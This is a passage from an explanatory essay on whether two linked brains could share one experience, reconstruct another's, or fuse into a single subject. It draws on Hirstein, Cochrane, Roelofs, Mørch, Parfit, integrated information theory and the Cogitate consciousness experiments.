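Hirstein's block is the natural remedy, because if surgeons stop the signals from Ben's frontal lobes, Ben gets the red as Ana's frontal lobes have shaped it. However, Hirstein also says that brain areas bind by resonating together, and it isn't clear that Ben's frontal lobes could resonate with Ana's temporal lobes if signals could travel only one way. Without the block, Ana and Ben might still share a single experience, but both would have influenced it, so it wouldn't be the one Ana would have had alone.

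Finally, Levy suggests that a sense of agency may affect how everything we experience feels. Hirstein points to moments of total absorption, when a person doesn't seem to be doing anything with what they perceive. Levy replies that a perception might have a quality for me that it wouldn't have for you merely because it is *ready* for my particular self to use. The best answer is that Ben might still have partial access to Ana's experience. Even if her readiness to slice the tomato adds something to her experience, he might experience the red without that addition. This depends on whether the red would stay the same when separated from the rest of her experience.

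### Whose experience a higher-order theory finds

*Higher-order theories* of consciousness are the best-developed versions of the rival view. In these theories, a representation in the sensory areas is conscious only if the brain also represents or indexes it in a further state, which they generally place in the prefrontal cortex (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026, *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*). Ana would consciously see red because she has both a perception of red and a higher-order state about that perception.

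Suppose the higher-order state contains the content of the experience. When signals from Ana's temporal lobes arrive, Ben's prefrontal cortex forms a state representing that *he* is seeing red, and he has his own experience of red. Ana's perceptual activity causes Ben's experience without being part of it, just as the tomato causes Ana's experience without being part of hers. Hirstein's operation would then produce only a reconstruction of Ana's experience in Ben.

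In other versions, the prefrontal cortex contains only a "pointer" to the sensory representation, much as a library catalogue lists a book's location without reproducing the book. These versions are more favorable to Hirstein's view, because Ana's pointer and Ben's could pick out the same representation of red. But if an experience consists of both a representation and a pointer, Ana and Ben still have two experiences, which overlap because they share the representation.

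The disagreement is clearest in the version of the operation that cuts Ana's own tracts. Hirstein holds that a conscious red remains in her brain and that Ben becomes aware of it. A higher-order theorist holds that she stops consciously seeing red when the surgeons make the cut, so she no longer has an experience for Ben to share. Asking Ana wouldn't help, because she needs her executive processes to answer, and on either view they no longer have access to the red.

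### What brain recordings show

Nobody has performed Hirstein's operation, but researchers have tested parts of its anatomical premise. The largest test is the Cogitate collaboration, in which supporters of two competing theories agreed on predictions beforehand and neutral researchers ran the experiments. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing an especially important part. Integrated information theory predicts that the basis of experience is mainly at the back of the brain.

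The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letter-like symbols. Each category had 20 examples, shown facing left, right or forward for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks of trials, people watched for a particular face and a particular object, which made the other faces and objects relevant to the task and the letters and symbols irrelevant. In other blocks, they watched for a particular letter and a particular symbol, so the faces and objects were irrelevant. The direction a picture faced never mattered to the task. The researchers could therefore look for brain activity that accompanied seeing a picture, whether or not it was relevant to the task. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) with 120 people, magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, with 102, and electrodes inside the skulls of 34 people with epilepsy.

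The results for the content of the pictures fit Hirstein's anatomical account fairly well. Ferrante and colleagues could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrodes towards the back of the brain, for roughly as long as the picture was visible. With prefrontal electrodes they managed about 70%, and only for a few tenths of a second. The difference was sharper for the direction a face was turned. They could read this from the back of the brain with about 95% accuracy when they combined trials, but found no sign of it in the prefrontal cortex with electrodes or fMRI. MEG did show a faint sign there, with 35% accuracy where guessing would give 33%, but this may have leaked in from areas further back. Adding prefrontal data to data from the back of the brain never improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

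| What the researchers looked for | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a picture showed a face or an object | Clear, for about as long as the picture lasted | Weaker and brief |
| Which way a face was turned | Clear at first, then faded | Absent or barely above chance |
| Which particular object it was | Present throughout | Absent |
| A response when the picture disappeared | Present at some sites | Almost entirely absent |

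The last row was a particular problem for the workspace theory, which predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it vanishes, because the person's experience changes both times. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrode sites showed this pattern. Integrated information theory had a comparable failure, since it predicts that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised while a person goes on seeing a picture, and they didn't.

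Participants presumably saw which way the faces were turned. If their prefrontal cortex held no trace of this, then Hirstein is right that the prefrontal cortex doesn't contain everything people see. Ferrante and colleagues point out that the results also challenge higher-order theories on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. Those theories would turn Hirstein's operation into reconstruction. The results don't challenge the pointer version, on which the prefrontal cortex only enables us to be conscious of content held further back in the brain.

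These results don't show that activity at the back of the brain is an experience by itself. Supporters of integrated information theory have read them as evidence that the posterior areas are enough. But all the participants had working frontal lobes, and many prefrontal sites responded briefly when a picture appeared. Perhaps that response makes the picture conscious. The participants also saw all the pictures clearly, so the experiment couldn't compare conscious and unconscious perception. And a computer's ability to read something from a brain area doesn't show that the person's experience is there, since a computer could also read a good deal about the tomato from Ana's retina.

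The results are also awkward for Hirstein because information about which way a face was turned faded from the back of the brain after about half a second, even when the picture stayed up longer. If people kept seeing which way the face was turned, the experience wasn't in a lasting pattern of activity that these methods could detect, so Ben's frontal lobes would have to connect to something nobody has found yet.

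Other experiments do compare seen with unseen stimuli. Stockart and colleagues reviewed 37 articles on recordings from inside the human skull, and found the most consistent evidence in the visual areas beyond the primary visual cortex. In one of their own experiments, 29 patients looked at faces so faint that they sometimes missed them. The researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether a patient had pressed a button to report a face. When they applied it to trials on which the patients made no report, it could still tell stronger faces from weaker ones using activity in the visual areas on the underside of the brain, but not in the frontal and parietal areas. This suggests that some frontal activity in earlier experiments came from preparing a report. The researchers warn that they may have missed a signal, since recordings from large groups of cells can fail to pick up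 the activity of a few.

Some evidence points the other way. Stockart and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Aru and colleagues in which people found a degraded picture easier to see if they had already looked at a clear version. Making the degraded picture itself clearer increased activity in most of the visual sites that responded to a particular category, but having already seen the clear version didn't. These areas may therefore do something that comes before the experience. Or perhaps the earlier look changed only what people were willing to report.

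The thalamus may do more than help with binding. In recordings that Stockart and colleagues discuss, some of its inner parts responded differently to seen and unseen patterns within about 200 milliseconds, and signals flowed from them to the prefrontal cortex. The researchers who made the recordings suggest that these parts act as a gate to consciousness. If they do, Hirstein's surgeons need to know whether Ana's red has to pass through her gate or Ben's. If it has to pass through Ben's, it may become conscious only after it reaches his brain.

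Cogitate's other experiment did include unseen pictures. The Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* describes people playing an absorbing video game while conspicuous images appeared in the background, which they sometimes failed to notice. The images didn't have to be faint or brief to go unseen. In March 2026 Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues presented *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a conference poster reporting two such stages in a video-game experiment of this kind. For Hirstein, though, a player who doesn't notice an image may still have a conscious perception of it, since attention is what makes us conscious *of* things. He could attribute any difference between noticed and unnoticed images to a difference in awareness of the image. That makes his distinction very hard to refute with experiments of this type, but it also means they can't give it much support.

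Fallon and Pitts raise a more basic doubt. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, 2026) argues that the field has reached an impasse because it assumes that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. Hirstein assumes this too. If it is false, there may be no separate item in Ana's temporal lobes for the surgeons to connect to Ben.

Researchers could at least study the anatomy more closely in animals. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons in areas they choose. They could conceivably try Hirstein's operation on two monkeys, but Hirstein saw little philosophical use in that, because we would then have to work out what the monkey was experiencing.

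## One shared experience or two similar ones

Suppose surgeons have performed some version of Hirstein's operation, and Ana and Ben both describe the tomato as the same slightly orange red. They might be sharing one token experience, or having two that are exactly alike. *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (Cochrane, 2020) explains what the difference would be.

On Cochrane's account, Ana and Ben share the red if whatever makes it occur for her also makes it occur for him. They can respond to it differently. Ana may stare at the red while Ben barely notices it, and she may like it while he doesn't. The rest of their experience can stay separate, so that only Ana feels the knife in her hand.

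Cochrane calls the alternative *divergence*, although diverging experiences can match perfectly. It could happen if the signals branch before anyone has an experience. Ana's early visual processing would then send signals both to her own cortex, where they give rise to her experience of red, and to Ben's, where they give rise to his. Or Ana might have her experience first, and signals from it might cause a replica in Ben, which Cochrane describes as a kind of contagion. Her experience could affect what his is like, but there would still be two tokens.

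Both kinds of divergence are reconstruction, but they give Ben different knowledge. He can correctly think of Ana's red as "the experience that is causing this one" if he has a replica, but not if the signals branched, because then her experience didn't cause his.

### Why agreement doesn't settle it

Suppose Ana and Ben agree about the hue, the highlight on the skin and a darker patch near the stalk. Each further match may only mean that the link is copying more detail. Even if both felt that they had chosen to look at the highlight, this wouldn't show that they shared one experience, because the brain may recognise its own mental acts by internal cues, and the link could copy those too.

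Their behaviour wouldn't settle the question either. Two people could share an experience but have different attitudes to it, so if Ana ate the tomato and Ben refused it, that wouldn't show that their experiences were separate. Cochrane thinks it would be stronger evidence of sharing if they acted as a unit, for example by spontaneously starting the same sentence together. But Ana might be controlling both bodies while Ben passively has a copy of her experience of acting.

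Brain recordings could give some evidence against sharing. If the relevant activity in the two brains were clearly out of step, Ben would probably have a replica, assuming that experiences happen at the same time as the activity underlying them. Synchronised activity, though, could be either two similar processes or one circuit that extends across both brains.

Cochrane also imagines a result that more strongly suggests a shared experience. Ana and Ben both report seeing something move, but only Ana has any activity in V5, a visual area associated with motion. Still, something must be happening in Ben's brain for him to make a report. A sceptic can say that his experience arises only when Ana's V5 interacts with his brain, and that hers arises when it interacts with the rest of her own.

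### One note in two chords

Ana and Ben can share the red only if an experience has parts that can keep their character when the rest of the experience is different. Cochrane illustrates this with a chord. Ana and Ben share the experience of a D, but Ana hears it with an F sharp, which makes a major third, and Ben hears it with an F natural, which makes a minor third. Their overall experiences differ, but each of them can pick out something the D contributes, which would change if another note replaced it.

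This shows that the D makes a recognisable contribution to both chords, but perhaps not exactly the *same* one. In White's illusion, areas of identical colour look lighter or darker depending on the colours around them. If Ana sees the tomato on a white plate and the link gives it to Ben against darkness, her red and his may look different. If so, there would have to be two experiences, because a single experience can't look two ways at once.

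Cochrane accepts that sharing is possible only if the unshared context doesn't change the quality of the shared part. He argues that context often changes an experience less than it seems to. For example, a person who feels two taps during a single flash of light may see two flashes, but they could be misinterpreting one brief experience. A food may taste the same to someone who loves it and someone it disgusts, if they differ only in which details they attend to or what they associate with it.

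He is less sure about White's illusion. He answers that the conjoined twins he has in mind have access to each other's visual fields, and so may share the illusion as well. Ben doesn't have that access unless the cable carries the plate as well as the tomato. A link that transmits only a patch of colour may therefore be a less plausible way to share that colour than one that transmits the whole scene.

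*Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap* (Mørch 2025) describes Basile's more general version of the objection. According to Basile, coffee in Naples doesn't taste exactly as it does in Edinburgh, because everything else the drinker is experiencing subtly affects the taste. If all experiences are like this, and an experience is nothing more than how it feels, then one experience can't occur in two different contexts. Mørch finds the argument powerful but notes that such strong holism may well be false.

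Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, thinks the argument fails even if the holism is true. Basile assumes that only Ana's other experiences can affect her experiences. But holists claim that an experience depends on whatever is unified with it, and if Ana and Ben share an experience, this may include some of Ben's. The shared D would then sound the same to both, because the F sharp and the F natural would both affect it, even though each listener hears only one of those notes.

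It is hard to imagine what this would be like. Roelofs compares it to looking at a coffee cup. You see only the front, but you see it *as* the front of something that also has a back. Similarly, Ana would experience the D as part of something larger, some of which she couldn't hear.

Cochrane and Roelofs therefore defend sharing in incompatible ways. For Cochrane, a note that only Ben hears can't alter the D he shares with Ana. On the view Roelofs describes, the D might sound different to Ana if Ben's F natural stopped. Cochrane's version is easier to imagine, but White's illusion is a bigger problem for it.

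### Coffee, rain and a shared red

Cochrane borrows *phenomenal unity* from the philosopher Tim Bayne. Two experiences are unified when there is something it is like to have them together. Suppose Ana sees red while smelling coffee, and Ben has the same token experience of red while hearing rain. The red is then unified with both the smell and the sound. If unity were *transitive*, as being the same height is, the smell would have to be unified with the sound too, but nobody is having those two experiences together. So two people can share an experience only if unity isn't transitive across subjects, though it can still be transitive within each of them.

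A few philosophers have considered a similar account of split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum has been surgically cut. On this account, an emotion might be unified with what each hemisphere perceives, although the two hemispheres' perceptions aren't unified with each other. A common objection is that we can't imagine having a partly unified consciousness. Schechter replies that we can't imagine having two separate streams of consciousness either. The objection is even weaker in Ana and Ben's case, because there are two points of view to imagine, and each is unified in the ordinary way.

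Mørch argues that overlapping subjects are contradictory. Her argument, which builds on work by Miller, assumes that a subject is only a bundle of experiences, not a further thing that has them. She thinks the experiences in such a bundle must be unified with each other and not with any others. To be part of Ben, the shared red would have to be unified with the rain. But the rain isn't part of Ana, so if the red is part of her, it can't be unified with the rain.

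This contradiction disappears if a subject is distinct from its experiences, since two subjects could then have the same experience. Mørch objects that we never find a subject distinct from its experiences when we introspect, and that we shouldn't posit one just to allow overlap. Roelofs still treats subjects as bundles of experiences and drops the requirement that a bundle be unified with nothing else. But then a very large number of bundles count as subjects, including Ana's visual experiences minus one tiny patch.

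A defender of sharing can make a smaller change and say that a bundle is complete when no further experience is unified with *every* member of it. The red and the coffee then make up one complete bundle, because the rain is unified only with the red, and the red and the rain make up another. This change doesn't help with Mørch's main case, a subject that lies wholly inside a larger one. But to rule out sharing between Ana and Ben, she needs to assume that whatever is unified with one member of a bundle belongs with all the others, which is very close to assuming that unity is transitive.

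### Where an experience happens

Even if the idea of two people sharing one experience is coherent, we need a reason to think it would happen. The behaviour and reports of linked people can't provide that reason, so Cochrane looks for it in a general principle about the brain.

Cochrane developed his argument for the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, the conjoined twins in Langland-Hassan's example, whose brains are connected at the thalamus. Each can report some of what happens to the other's body. When Cochrane wrote, no peer-reviewed scientific study of the twins had been published, so he relied on documentaries and newspaper articles. He and Kang (*Shared consciousness and asymmetry*) even disagree about which twin says "my sister has a headache" in the same documentary.

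Cochrane's argument has roughly four steps:

1. There is no single place in the brain where everything becomes conscious.
2. Each aspect of a conscious experience occurs where the brain processes that aspect, and the brain doesn't generally copy it somewhere else to make it conscious.
3. The link gives both people access to some of the same processing.
4. When both are conscious of what is processed there, they therefore share that part of their experience.

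Neuroscientists have never found the kind of place whose existence the first step denies. The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Cochrane calls the *locality* of content. He claims that the red stays in the colour area even if activity there isn't conscious by itself and some further process, perhaps involving other parts of the brain, has to make it conscious.

Cochrane argues that copying would be wasteful and that evolution tends to reuse what is already there. If later stages contained more and more complete copies, they would start to look like the single place ruled out in the first step. He adds that damaging or stimulating a particular site can remove or produce a particular aspect of experience.

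The evidence from damage is weaker than it looks. Cutting the optic nerve also takes away colour, but few people think that colour experiences occur there. Cochrane grants that a site might be necessary for an aspect of experience without being sufficient, but thinks the simplest explanation is that the aspect occurs there. The Cogitate recordings give locality mixed support, because some, but not all, of the information at the back of the brain also appeared briefly in the prefrontal cortex.

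Cochrane focuses on pain because important stages of pain processing happen before or in the thalamus, where the twins' brains are joined. He mentions a patient with damage to the somatosensory cortex, which is involved at a later stage. The patient couldn't locate a pain in his arm but still felt something unpleasant "somewhere between his shoulder and hand". The twins might similarly share the unpleasantness of a pain while each brain located it separately.

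Most of the processing that distinguishes colours, edges and other visual details happens in the cortex, after signals pass through the thalamus. So a cable between Ana's thalamus and Ben's would be a less promising way to share the tomato's red than Hirstein's connection to later visual areas. But Cochrane thinks the thalamus might give access to even this later processing, because signals run in both directions between it and the cortex.

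### What a holist denies

Cochrane tests his argument against three views about how brain activity becomes conscious. According to Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, individual brain areas can make their contents conscious independently of each other. This view is the most favourable to sharing, because Ana's colour area would produce a conscious red by itself and Ben would only need access to it.

Jesse Prinz, whose view is less local, thinks perceptual content becomes conscious when the brain has integrated it at a fairly high level and made it available to working memory, which holds information ready for use. Several circuits can do this at once, but the thalamus comes too early in the process to be one of them. Ana and Ben also have separate working memories, though Cochrane replies that a single instance of red could be available to both.

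Prinz believes that this availability depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm. A critic might suggest that some neurons in Ana's colour area fire in rhythm with her working memory while others fire in rhythm with Ben's, giving each of them a separate experience of red. Cochrane admits that current methods couldn't rule this out. But he sees no reason to think that neurons processing a single aspect of an experience can follow two rhythms at once, and he considers the suggestion an ad hoc way to avoid concluding that the experience is shared.

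Bayne's view is the most holistic. He agrees that an experience has parts, but thinks they become conscious only as a group. A holist can accept that there is no single place where everything becomes conscious, that Ana's brain processes colour in a particular area, and that the link gives Ben access to that area. But the holist rejects the second step of the argument, that a conscious red occurs in that area. On this view, the activity there contributes to two conscious wholes, Ana's and Ben's, each with its own red.

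Cochrane objects that, on this view, the brain has to represent the red twice, once in the colour area and once in the interaction between brain areas. He also thinks the interaction is too simple to represent a particular shade, because it seems to consist only of areas synchronising with or stimulating each other.

But the holist needn't say that the interaction carries the red. Ana's colour area could take part in two experiences, just as one hand can take part in two separate handshakes. Cochrane would reply that the essential part of both experiences, what the red is like, is still in the shared area. But the holist thinks the red isn't like anything until the whole experience exists, so Cochrane would be assuming what the holist denies.

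Cochrane accepts that sharing is impossible if consciousness consists entirely in integrating information across the brain. He concludes that the twins probably share some experiences, but someone who finds this holistic view as plausible as locality should be much less confident.

### Changing one person's red

Cochrane argues that sharing and divergence are different accounts even if the evidence fits both, because an experiment could in principle distinguish them. The experimenter would try to change the quality of Ana's red, perhaps by making it slightly more orange, without changing Ben's. If this can be done, they have two experiences; otherwise, they have one.

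The experimenter would have to intervene in Ana's brain after the signals have left for Ben's. An orange filter in front of her eyes would change what both people saw, even if Ben had only a replica. A change in what Ana says wouldn't be enough to show that her experience of the red had changed, because the intervention might have altered only her ability to report it or the context in which she experiences it.

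Nobody can run this test today. Neuroscientists can't control the activity underlying an experience precisely enough to change only the experience's quality, and Cochrane notes that trying would be too invasive.

Better equipment would solve only part of the problem. Suppose that stimulating Ben's prefrontal cortex makes him report orange while Ana still reports red. A higher-order theorist could say that Ben's experience has changed, so there must have been two experiences. Cochrane could say that Ben has only misjudged the red they share. To decide between them, we would need to know which brain activity the experience consists in, and that is largely what they disagree about. The test does show that "one red or two?" can be about more than how we use a word, at least if there are facts about which changes are possible.

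### Whether a cable makes two people overlap

Roelofs also defended sharing in the 2019 book *Combining Minds*, but with a restriction that matters for Ana and Ben. In the blog post *Why Think About Composite Subjectivity?*, Roelofs explains that a person's experiences may also belong to that person's parts, or to systems that contain or overlap with that person, but not to a wholly separate person. Some physical properties can be shared in this way. If conjoined twins share a liver, both metabolise alcohol when the liver does, but the metabolising happens only once.

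In a review of Roelofs's *Combining Minds*, Schwitzgebel (2021) says that the book doesn't decisively refute the idea that experiences are private. But Schwitzgebel agrees that the idea is less compelling when we consider subjects who share a region of the brain.

A cable might not make Ana and Ben overlap. Roelofs says that two people with radio transmitters in their brains could remain wholly separate even if the transmitters unified some of their experiences. The pair would then have to be, or belong to, a further conscious subject. Hirstein's operation is harder to classify. If Ben is only what lies inside his skull, extra nerve fibres don't make Ana's visual areas part of him. If he includes whatever supports his experiences, part of him may now be in Ana's head. Cochrane favours something like the second answer, since he sees no reason in principle why the neural basis of a person's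 experience couldn't extend into another brain.

In his paper on the twins, Kang suspects that a shared experience wouldn't feel shared. He points out that the twins have never reported a marked difference between shared and unshared experiences, so he thinks they would need further information to tell which were shared. This counts against Hirstein's expectation that Ben would sense that the red was not his own. But the twins have been connected since before birth, so their reports may not show what a newly linked adult would notice.

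Whether there is one experience or two could matter morally. Mørch reports Roelofs and Sebo's suggestion that a single pain may not matter more when more subjects feel it. On this view, a headache that Ana and Ben shared would be no worse than the same headache in Ana alone, while two exactly similar headaches would be worse. Many people would find that hard to accept, because Ben gets a headache whether he shares Ana's or has his own.

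## When the link makes a single new subject

Sharing an experience requires Ana and Ben to remain two subjects, but a thick enough cable between their brains might make them one. The main reason to think so is that something like that cable already connects the two hemispheres of each person's brain.

Ana's right hemisphere handles the left half of what she sees, and her left hemisphere handles the right half. Yet the neuroscientist Christof Koch observes in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* that people don't see a vertical line where the halves meet. The corpus callosum seems to have a lot to do with this. If surgeons have cut it to treat epilepsy, and experimenters show a word only to the right hemisphere, the patient typically says he saw nothing, because he speaks with his left hemisphere. But his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out the object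 the word names. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) also mentions a boy whose right hemisphere answered "racing driver" and whose left answered "draftsman" when researchers questioned each about his future.

Many people conclude that cutting the corpus callosum leaves two subjects in one skull. If so, adding fibres between two brains might merge two subjects into one. But the corpus callosum can't be the only thing that unites the two halves of a brain, since people born without one have relatively few problems. Their brains apparently find other routes, which suggests that having a single subject depends on how well the two halves exchange information.

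### Parfit's exam and his fusion

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagined being able to disconnect his hemispheres as easily as blinking. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, so he divides his mind and tries one with each hand. While he works with his right hand, he can see his left hand writing but has no idea how that calculation is going. When he reunites his mind, he suddenly seems to remember thinking out both calculations, each without any awareness of the other.

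This makes it easier to imagine two streams of experience merging. But both streams belong to one person, who had an undivided mind at the start of the exam. Parfit then describes two people whose bodies grow together while they are unconscious. One person wakes up and seems to remember living both lives. Some of their traits can coexist. If one likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and plans to visit both cities. Opposing traits cancel out. If someone who hates red hair and always votes Labour fused with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative, the result would be a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair.

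Parfit was interested in whether people survive this, and he took the biology for granted.

### How two brains could come to attend as one

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose a split-brain operation in reverse, which would connect two brains much as the corpus callosum connects two hemispheres. Since the corpus callosum has 200 to 250 million fibres, they think the link would need at least millions of connections, whereas one of the implants they cite had 96 electrodes.

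Their account relies on *biased competition*, a model of attention. Suppose Ana is looking at a tomato beside a knife. Within each area of her cortex, neurons that represent the tomato compete with neurons that represent the knife, and signals from other areas influence which group wins. Because the areas keep influencing each other, they tend to settle on the same object, in this case the tomato, and Ana attends to it. With enough fibres between them, her cortex and Ben's would influence each other's competitions too. If the tomato won in her brain, the sound of rain outside Ben's window would become more likely to lose in his. Eventually the two brains would have a single focus of attention.

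This wouldn't happen immediately after the operation, because each area has to learn from experience what its new inputs mean. Sotala and Valpola also describe an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the cortex, and expect a brain to need months or even years to grow together with one. They prefer this device to a direct connection between brains because it might let people pool their memories while each kept a separate train of thought.

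Sotala and Valpola explain how two brains could have one attentional process, but they explicitly leave aside the hard problem of why brain processes come with experience. To conclude that there would be one subject, we also need a theory of which physical systems are subjects.

### How integrated information theory counts subjects

Integrated information theory, one of the two theories in the Cogitate experiments, has an exact rule for when a link makes a single new subject. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

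Take any set of units, such as neurons, in its current state, and treat everything outside the set as a fixed background. Then work out how strongly the current state determines the set's own next state:

intrinsic information = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the current state leads to a particular next state, and q is the average probability of that next state over every state the set could have started in. Suppose two lamps each copy the other's previous state. If one is on and the other is off, the next state is certain, so p is 1. There are four possible states, so q is ¼, and the lamps have 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits of intrinsic information. If both lamps flickered at random, p and q would both be ¼ and the intrinsic information would be zero.

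The next step is to cut the set into parts by replacing the connections between them with noise, and measure how much of this information disappears. Cutting both connections between the lamps makes every next state equally likely again, so they lose all of it. A larger system can be cut in many ways, and the theory uses the cut that loses the least information relative to the size of the cut. It also requires the same calculation for the past, based on how strongly the current state points to a particular cause. The lower of the two results is the system's integrated information, φ ("small phi").

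The last step is *exclusion*. Many overlapping sets of units can have some integrated information, but only the set with the highest φ is conscious. In a simulated network of three units, for example, two of the units together have a φ of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and one of the pair has 0.06 by itself. According to the theory, the pair has a minute amount of consciousness and the trio has none, although the trio is nearly as well integrated.

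Capital Φ is a separate quantity that measures how much consciousness the winning set has. *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2015) used an earlier version of the theory in which Φ also determined the winning set, which is why many accounts of fusion compare the Φ of two brains.

### Ana at 40, Ben at 35

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana's brain has a φ of 40 and Ben's has 35. If only a few fibres connect them, the two brains taken together might have a φ of only 5, because the system is easy to divide at those fibres. *System Integrated Information* (2022) gives a small example with four units in two tightly connected pairs and weak connections between the pairs. The system's integrated information is only about a fifth of its intrinsic information.

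| Fibres | Ana's brain | Ben's brain | Both together | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | 40 | 35 | 5 | Ana and Ben |
| Many | 40 | 35 | 38 | Ana and Ben |
| Slightly more | 40 | 35 | 41 | One new subject |

If the combined system scores 38, it scores higher than Ben's brain but lower than Ana's. Ana's brain has the highest score, so she remains a subject, and her neurons can't be part of another one. Ben's brain then has the highest score among the remaining systems, so he remains a subject too. If the combined system scores 41, it becomes the single subject, and Ana and Ben are no longer separate subjects. It doesn't need to reach 75, the sum of their scores, because it only has to exceed the higher one.

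The change is abrupt even if φ rises smoothly. A few extra fibres might take the combined score from just under 40 to just over it, and the number of subjects would drop from two to one with no stage in between. Tononi and Koch predict that, in the other direction, if someone gradually weakened the fibres of the corpus callosum, one experience would suddenly become two. They also explain why conversation doesn't fuse people. Two people talking do form an integrated system, but its score is far below that of either brain.

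The table leaves out sets that include only part of a brain, which the theory also scores. Ana's brain together with some of Ben's visual cortex, for example, might score higher than any other set. Ana would then gain those neurons, and Ben would continue as a smaller subject. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes, but Ana and Ben might not go straight from two whole people to one.

It also rules out sharing, because Ana's colour area can't belong to two conscious systems at once. While she and Ben are separate, the area is part of her and only a background condition for him, so its signals can affect his experience but can't be part of it, which makes this reconstruction. Once the combined system becomes the conscious one, the area belongs to the new subject, which makes it fusion.

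One reason the theory's supporters give for exclusion is that every experience is definite. Ana sees the whole scene in front of her, not just its left half, and she doesn't see the wall behind her. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, think exclusion is a reasonable assumption but admit that, unlike the theory's other starting points, it isn't obvious from introspection. Ana can tell that her experience has limits, but she can't tell by introspection whether part of it also belongs to somebody else.

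Tononi and Koch add that if a neuron belonged to two conscious systems, we would be double-counting the difference it makes. But a surveyor can include a shared wall in the plans of both houses without counting it as two. Exclusion may still be true, but these arguments don't show that sharing is impossible.

### Koch's prediction

According to the website for Koch's book *The Feeling of Life Itself*, two artificially connected minds would become one. GeekWire quotes Koch describing the merger more dramatically: "our death coincides with the birth of a new amalgamated über-mind". In *DMT and Integrated Information Theory*, a conversation on organism.earth, he says that for this to happen, the Φ of the joined brains has to exceed that of each brain by itself.

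In June 2025 he put the idea to the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor during a debate, which Mind Matters transcribed in *Neuroscientist Christof Koch proposes a bold brain experiment*. Koch imagined that something like Neuralink's implants could add 200 million fibres between their brains. At first he would still be Christof and would see through Egnor's eyes, as if using augmented reality. Past a certain number of fibres, a single mind with four hemispheres, two mouths, four arms and four legs would replace their separate minds.

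Egnor replied that a natural version of the experiment already exists in the Hogan twins, who share some sensations but have different personalities and sometimes fight. He thinks this shows that the intellect isn't material. Koch answered that the twins' thalamic bridge leaves each of them with her own cortical hemispheres. If it joined their cortices, particularly the prefrontal parts, he would expect them to have a single intellect. His answer seems to meet the objection, because if thinking depends on the cortex, two cortices should produce two thinkers. But it also means that the twins aren't evidence for his prediction.

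Koch's 200 million is just the number of fibers in the corpus callosum. He can't calculate the real threshold, because nobody can calculate φ for a brain. Even a system of 100 units can be divided in two in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. Barrett and colleagues point out that Φ isn't even well defined for real physical systems, and that nobody has ever computed it for one. Researchers have measured only rough stand-ins. So although there is a threshold according to the theory, we can't tell whether Ana and Ben are anywhere near it.

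### Broadcasting, and cases with no definite number

Global workspace theory suggests another way to count subjects. If broadcasting makes a content conscious, the number of subjects should depend on how far the broadcasts reach. Suppose the tomato wins the competition in Ana's brain, and her signals must then compete again to enter Ben's workspace. There are two workspaces, and presumably two subjects. If there is only one competition, and whatever wins it is immediately available to both people's memory and speech, there is one workspace. Sotala and Valpola's merger looks much like this. They rely on work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who found that people can recall a stimulus after a delay only if it activated the whole cortical network.

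The two theories disagree about an idle cable. Tononi and Koch think that silent neurons can contribute to an experience, provided they *could* fire and make a difference. If so, 200 million working fibres might fuse Ana and Ben into one subject even when hardly any signals were crossing. On the workspace theory, they would remain two subjects while the cable carried no signals, because nothing would be broadcast between them.

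Broadcasting can also be partial. For example, everything Ana sees might reach both people's memory and speech, while nothing she hears does. The workspace theory has no obvious threshold at which two half-joined workspaces become one. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson argue that in cases like this the number of subjects may be indeterminate, neither definitely one nor definitely two. Parfit made a similar point about identity over time. We don't think there must be a correct answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066, and he saw no reason to think personal identity was different.

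Such indeterminacy is harder to accept about experience than about nations. A nation's identity depends partly on how we choose to describe it, but it seems that Ben is either feeling something or he isn't. Still, the indeterminacy might concern only how many subjects there are, not whether anyone is feeling anything. In that case, there would definitely be an experience of red, but no fact about whether Ben or a larger subject had it.

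### An attempt to extend one brain

Karim Jerbi, a psychologist at the University of Montreal, and his student Jordan O'Byrne designed an experiment to test a related prediction of integrated information theory using one brain and a computer. Chipkin (2022) interviewed them for *Expanding the Mind (Literally)* after they won a grant of more than $88,000 from the research funder FQXi.

A volunteer looks at an ambiguous image, such as a fractal, while a scanner records the magnetic fields from her brain. If she starts to see a face in the pattern, as people do in clouds, an algorithm detects this from her brain activity and makes the image more like a face. That changes her brain activity, which changes the image again. O'Byrne hypothesizes that if the exchange is fast and rich enough, the device will count as part of her brain as far as consciousness is concerned. Turning on the loop should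 then noticeably change her experience.

The volunteers were to describe their experience and fill in a questionnaire from research on psychedelic drugs. They would then watch a replay of the images from their session, without the loop, and rate how closely it resembled the original experience. This is a sensible control because the images are identical both times. The experiment was still a plan when Chipkin interviewed the researchers in August 2022, so there were no results.

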